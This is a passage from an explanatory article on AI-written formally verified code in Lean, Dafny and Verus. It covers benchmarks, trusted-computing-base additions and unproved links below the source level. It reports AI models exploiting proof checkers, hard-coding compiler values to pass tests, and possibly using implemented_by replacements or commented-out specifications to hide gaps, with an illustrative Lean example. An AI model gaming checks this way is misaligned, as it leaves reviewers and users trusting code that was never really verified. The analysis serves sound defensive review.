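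Their overview of results is also generous in places. For one set of number types, it lists only the translation into Lean under "What was proved", but a translation is not a theorem. The project is still valuable because it identifies concrete obstacles. For example, Aeneas could not handle calls to outside libraries, and the Lean tools initially required incompatible versions of Lean. Microsoft's SymCrypt project suggests that rewriting isn't always necessary. According to the Lean project, SymCrypt uses Aeneas to verify its Rust code as engineers wrote it.

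### What benchmarks count as success

Benchmarks measure how often AI models can produce verified code. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, with a median of nine lines of code. A model may have to write the code, the specification, the proof, or any combination of these. Code succeeds if it passes tests, and a proof succeeds if Lean accepts it.

One task is to remove the element at position *k* from an array. The specification requires that the result is one element shorter, that the elements before *k* stay the same, and that the later ones move one place left. Each requirement rules out a different mistake. For the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and *k* = 2 (counting from 0), the right answer is 1, 2, 4, 5. Without the third requirement, a program could return 1, 2, 4, 4 and still have a valid proof. Ye and colleagues therefore test specifications on wrong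 answers as well as right ones.

In their 2025 experiments, the best general model, o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but found a proof for only 4.9% in one attempt. Later that year, the company Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had reached 96.8% on this benchmark, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). The two proof scores may not be strictly comparable, because a specialized prover can use far more computation on each task than a general model uses in one attempt.

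*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications, most of them adapted from existing collections. A model gets a specification and must write both the code and the proof. In most experiments it had five attempts and received the error messages from each. Verus, one of the benchmark's three languages, is a version of Rust with specifications and proofs.

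| Language | Best single model | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The higher figures, which the paper's summary quotes, combine the successes of all nine models. They are also from 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models.

A solution counts if the language's checker accepts it and a separate script finds no cheating. The script looks for commands that switch off the checker, and the test program prevents the model from changing the specification. Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model might comment out the specification by opening a comment in one part of its answer and closing it in a later part, but no model did this.

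Bursuc and colleagues then read a random sample of successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that had been poorly translated from another language. So roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions had a valid proof of something other than the original task. They consider these legitimate solutions to a different task, which is fair for measuring a model's ability to prove things, but this is a serious error rate for someone who wants to use the code.

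#### Larger tasks, but the same end point

Newer benchmarks use larger programs. *Vero* (2026) has 43 tasks based on real software projects, in which the AI must write the code and proofs for a whole repository in Lean. This is harder than writing separate functions, because a choice in one file can make a proof in another much more difficult. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which models complete or repair Lean proofs within an existing project. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written verified code in Lean, mentions several other benchmarks, including VeriContest for competitive programming and AlgoVeri for classical algorithms.

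A model could score 100% on any of the benchmarks above without a proof about the compiled code or anything else below the source language. Verina runs a few tests on each program, so a gross compiler error might show up, but a proof counts as soon as Lean accepts it. Verus proofs cover slightly more of the machine's behavior than Dafny proofs, because Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers and the proofs have to rule out overflow. Rust's ordinary compiler then translates the program without a proof that the translation is correct.

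### How submitted code can enlarge the trusted computing base

An AI agent's code can add assumptions that the theorem's wording does not reveal. Take this short Lean file, written for illustration:

```
def fastCheck (n : Nat) : Bool := true

@[implemented_by fastCheck]
def check (n : Nat) : Bool := n < 10

theorem check_ok (n : Nat) (h : check n = true) : n < 10 := by
  simpa [check] using h
```

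The theorem states that `check` accepts only numbers below 10, which follows directly from the definition. But the second line makes the compiler use `fastCheck` instead, so the compiled program accepts every number. Lean's list of axioms for the theorem contains nothing suspicious, because the theorem is true of the definition.

With `native_decide`, the same replacement would let Lean prove that `check` accepts 11, even though its definition returns false for 11. The list of axioms would show that the proof relied on compiled code, but not which replacement made this possible.

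Different checks reveal different additions:

| Addition | What it adds to the trusted computing base | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | The truth of the unproved statement | List of axioms, compiler warning |
| New axiom | The truth of the axiom | List of axioms |
| `native_decide` | For the theorem itself, Lean's compiler, its runtime and all replaced functions | List of axioms |
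| `implemented_by` or `extern` | The claim that the replacement matches the definition | Search of the source code, including libraries |
| Changed definition or theorem | The claim that the new statement means the same as the old one | Comparison with the original statement |

A tool can also add a proof without sending it to the kernel, since Lean lets programs run while it processes a file. A reviewer can detect this by exporting the finished proofs and checking them again with a separate program. Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator, which checks that a submission proves the requested statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. Reviewers still have to search for replaced functions separately, because replacing a function doesn't affect the theorem.

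Some respectable tools add to what must be trusted. Klaus and colleagues list a 32-bit addition circuit verified with `bv_decide`, a Lean command that uses an external solver to find proofs about bits. By default, the command checks the solver's answer with compiled code, so the resulting theorem relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. This is a reasonable trade for speed, but it is an exception to the claim that only the kernel must be trusted.

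These checks matter more for AI-written code than for code by a careful colleague. A person who replaces a function usually wants it to be faster, but a model trained to pass a checker may learn to exploit the checker, as Lukas Helff and others reported in 2026 in a paper that *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* cites. Even a model that doesn't do this can replace a verified function with a C function because the verified one is slow, and a reviewer who reads only the theorems will miss the replacement.

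### AI-written compilers and compiler proofs

A compiler written and proved by AI would remove one of the largest unproved links. Anthropic has used a group of AI agents to write a C compiler. According to de Moura, they produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for under $20,000, and the compiler can compile Linux and several database systems. Nobody has proved it correct, and de Moura claims that it contains values hard-coded only to pass the tests. He has an interest in promoting proof over testing, but a large test suite can encourage such hard-coding.

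Ilya Sergey used Claude to help formalize and verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. Lean reports that the 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, while Sergey had to find the new proof strategies. This is evidence that AI can greatly speed up such work, but the proof concerns which programs Move should accept, not whether a compiler translates them correctly.

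It may be easier to prove each of a compiler's rewriting rules correct separately. LambdaClass' *Verified Code Optimization in Lean 4* describes a tool that optimizes mathematical formulas in Lean and turns them into C. Lean's kernel has checked the proofs of all but one of the algebraic rules. These proofs rule out errors in the rules they cover, but not in the C compiler that translates the output.

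None of the projects above includes an AI-written compiler with a proof of semantic preservation. The closest result is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's AI-written proof about the xv6 kernel, which doesn't depend on a compiler because it is about the kernel's machine code. AI-written proofs can therefore cover code below the source level when people design the project that way.

### Which links remain unproved

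The table compares four projects in which AI wrote some or all of the proofs. "Tested" means somebody seriously tested the link. "Assumed" means the project offers neither a proof nor such tests.

| Link | lean-zip | Zstandard decompressor | Plonky3 functions | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification matches what people want | Tested | Tested | Assumed | Tested |
| Input and output code | Tested | Assumed | Assumed | Proved |
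| Foreign code | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Proved |
| Extraction, or translation into the prover | Tested | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed |
| Compiler | Tested | Assumed | Assumed | Proved for one binary |
| Runtime | Tested | Assumed | Assumed | Proved |
| Hardware | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

"Foreign code" means the C bindings for lean-zip, which the blogger removed before fuzzing, and the kernel's assembly code for xv6. The first row can never contain "proved" because no proof can establish what people want.

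Hardware is the only link below the specification that all four projects leave unproved. Three of the four also lack a proof for the input and output code, foreign code, extraction, the compiler and the runtime, so these five links can't be ranked from the table. The bugs found in lean-zip suggest that input code and the runtime deserve attention first, since a file from an untrusted source reached both. Foreign code has had the least scrutiny, since even the lean-zip tests didn't cover it.

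Most of these gaps come from the tools, not from AI. A person who wrote lean-zip by hand would have used the same compiler and runtime, with the same overflow. AI makes the gaps more important in one respect, because if proofs about source code become easy to write, people will produce many more programs that are labeled "verified" and share the same few unproved components.

The four projects are not a representative sample. People wrote about them because they succeeded or because something interesting went wrong, and three use Lean. The xv6 team also specializes in verified operating systems, so its choice of what to prove is unlikely to be typical.
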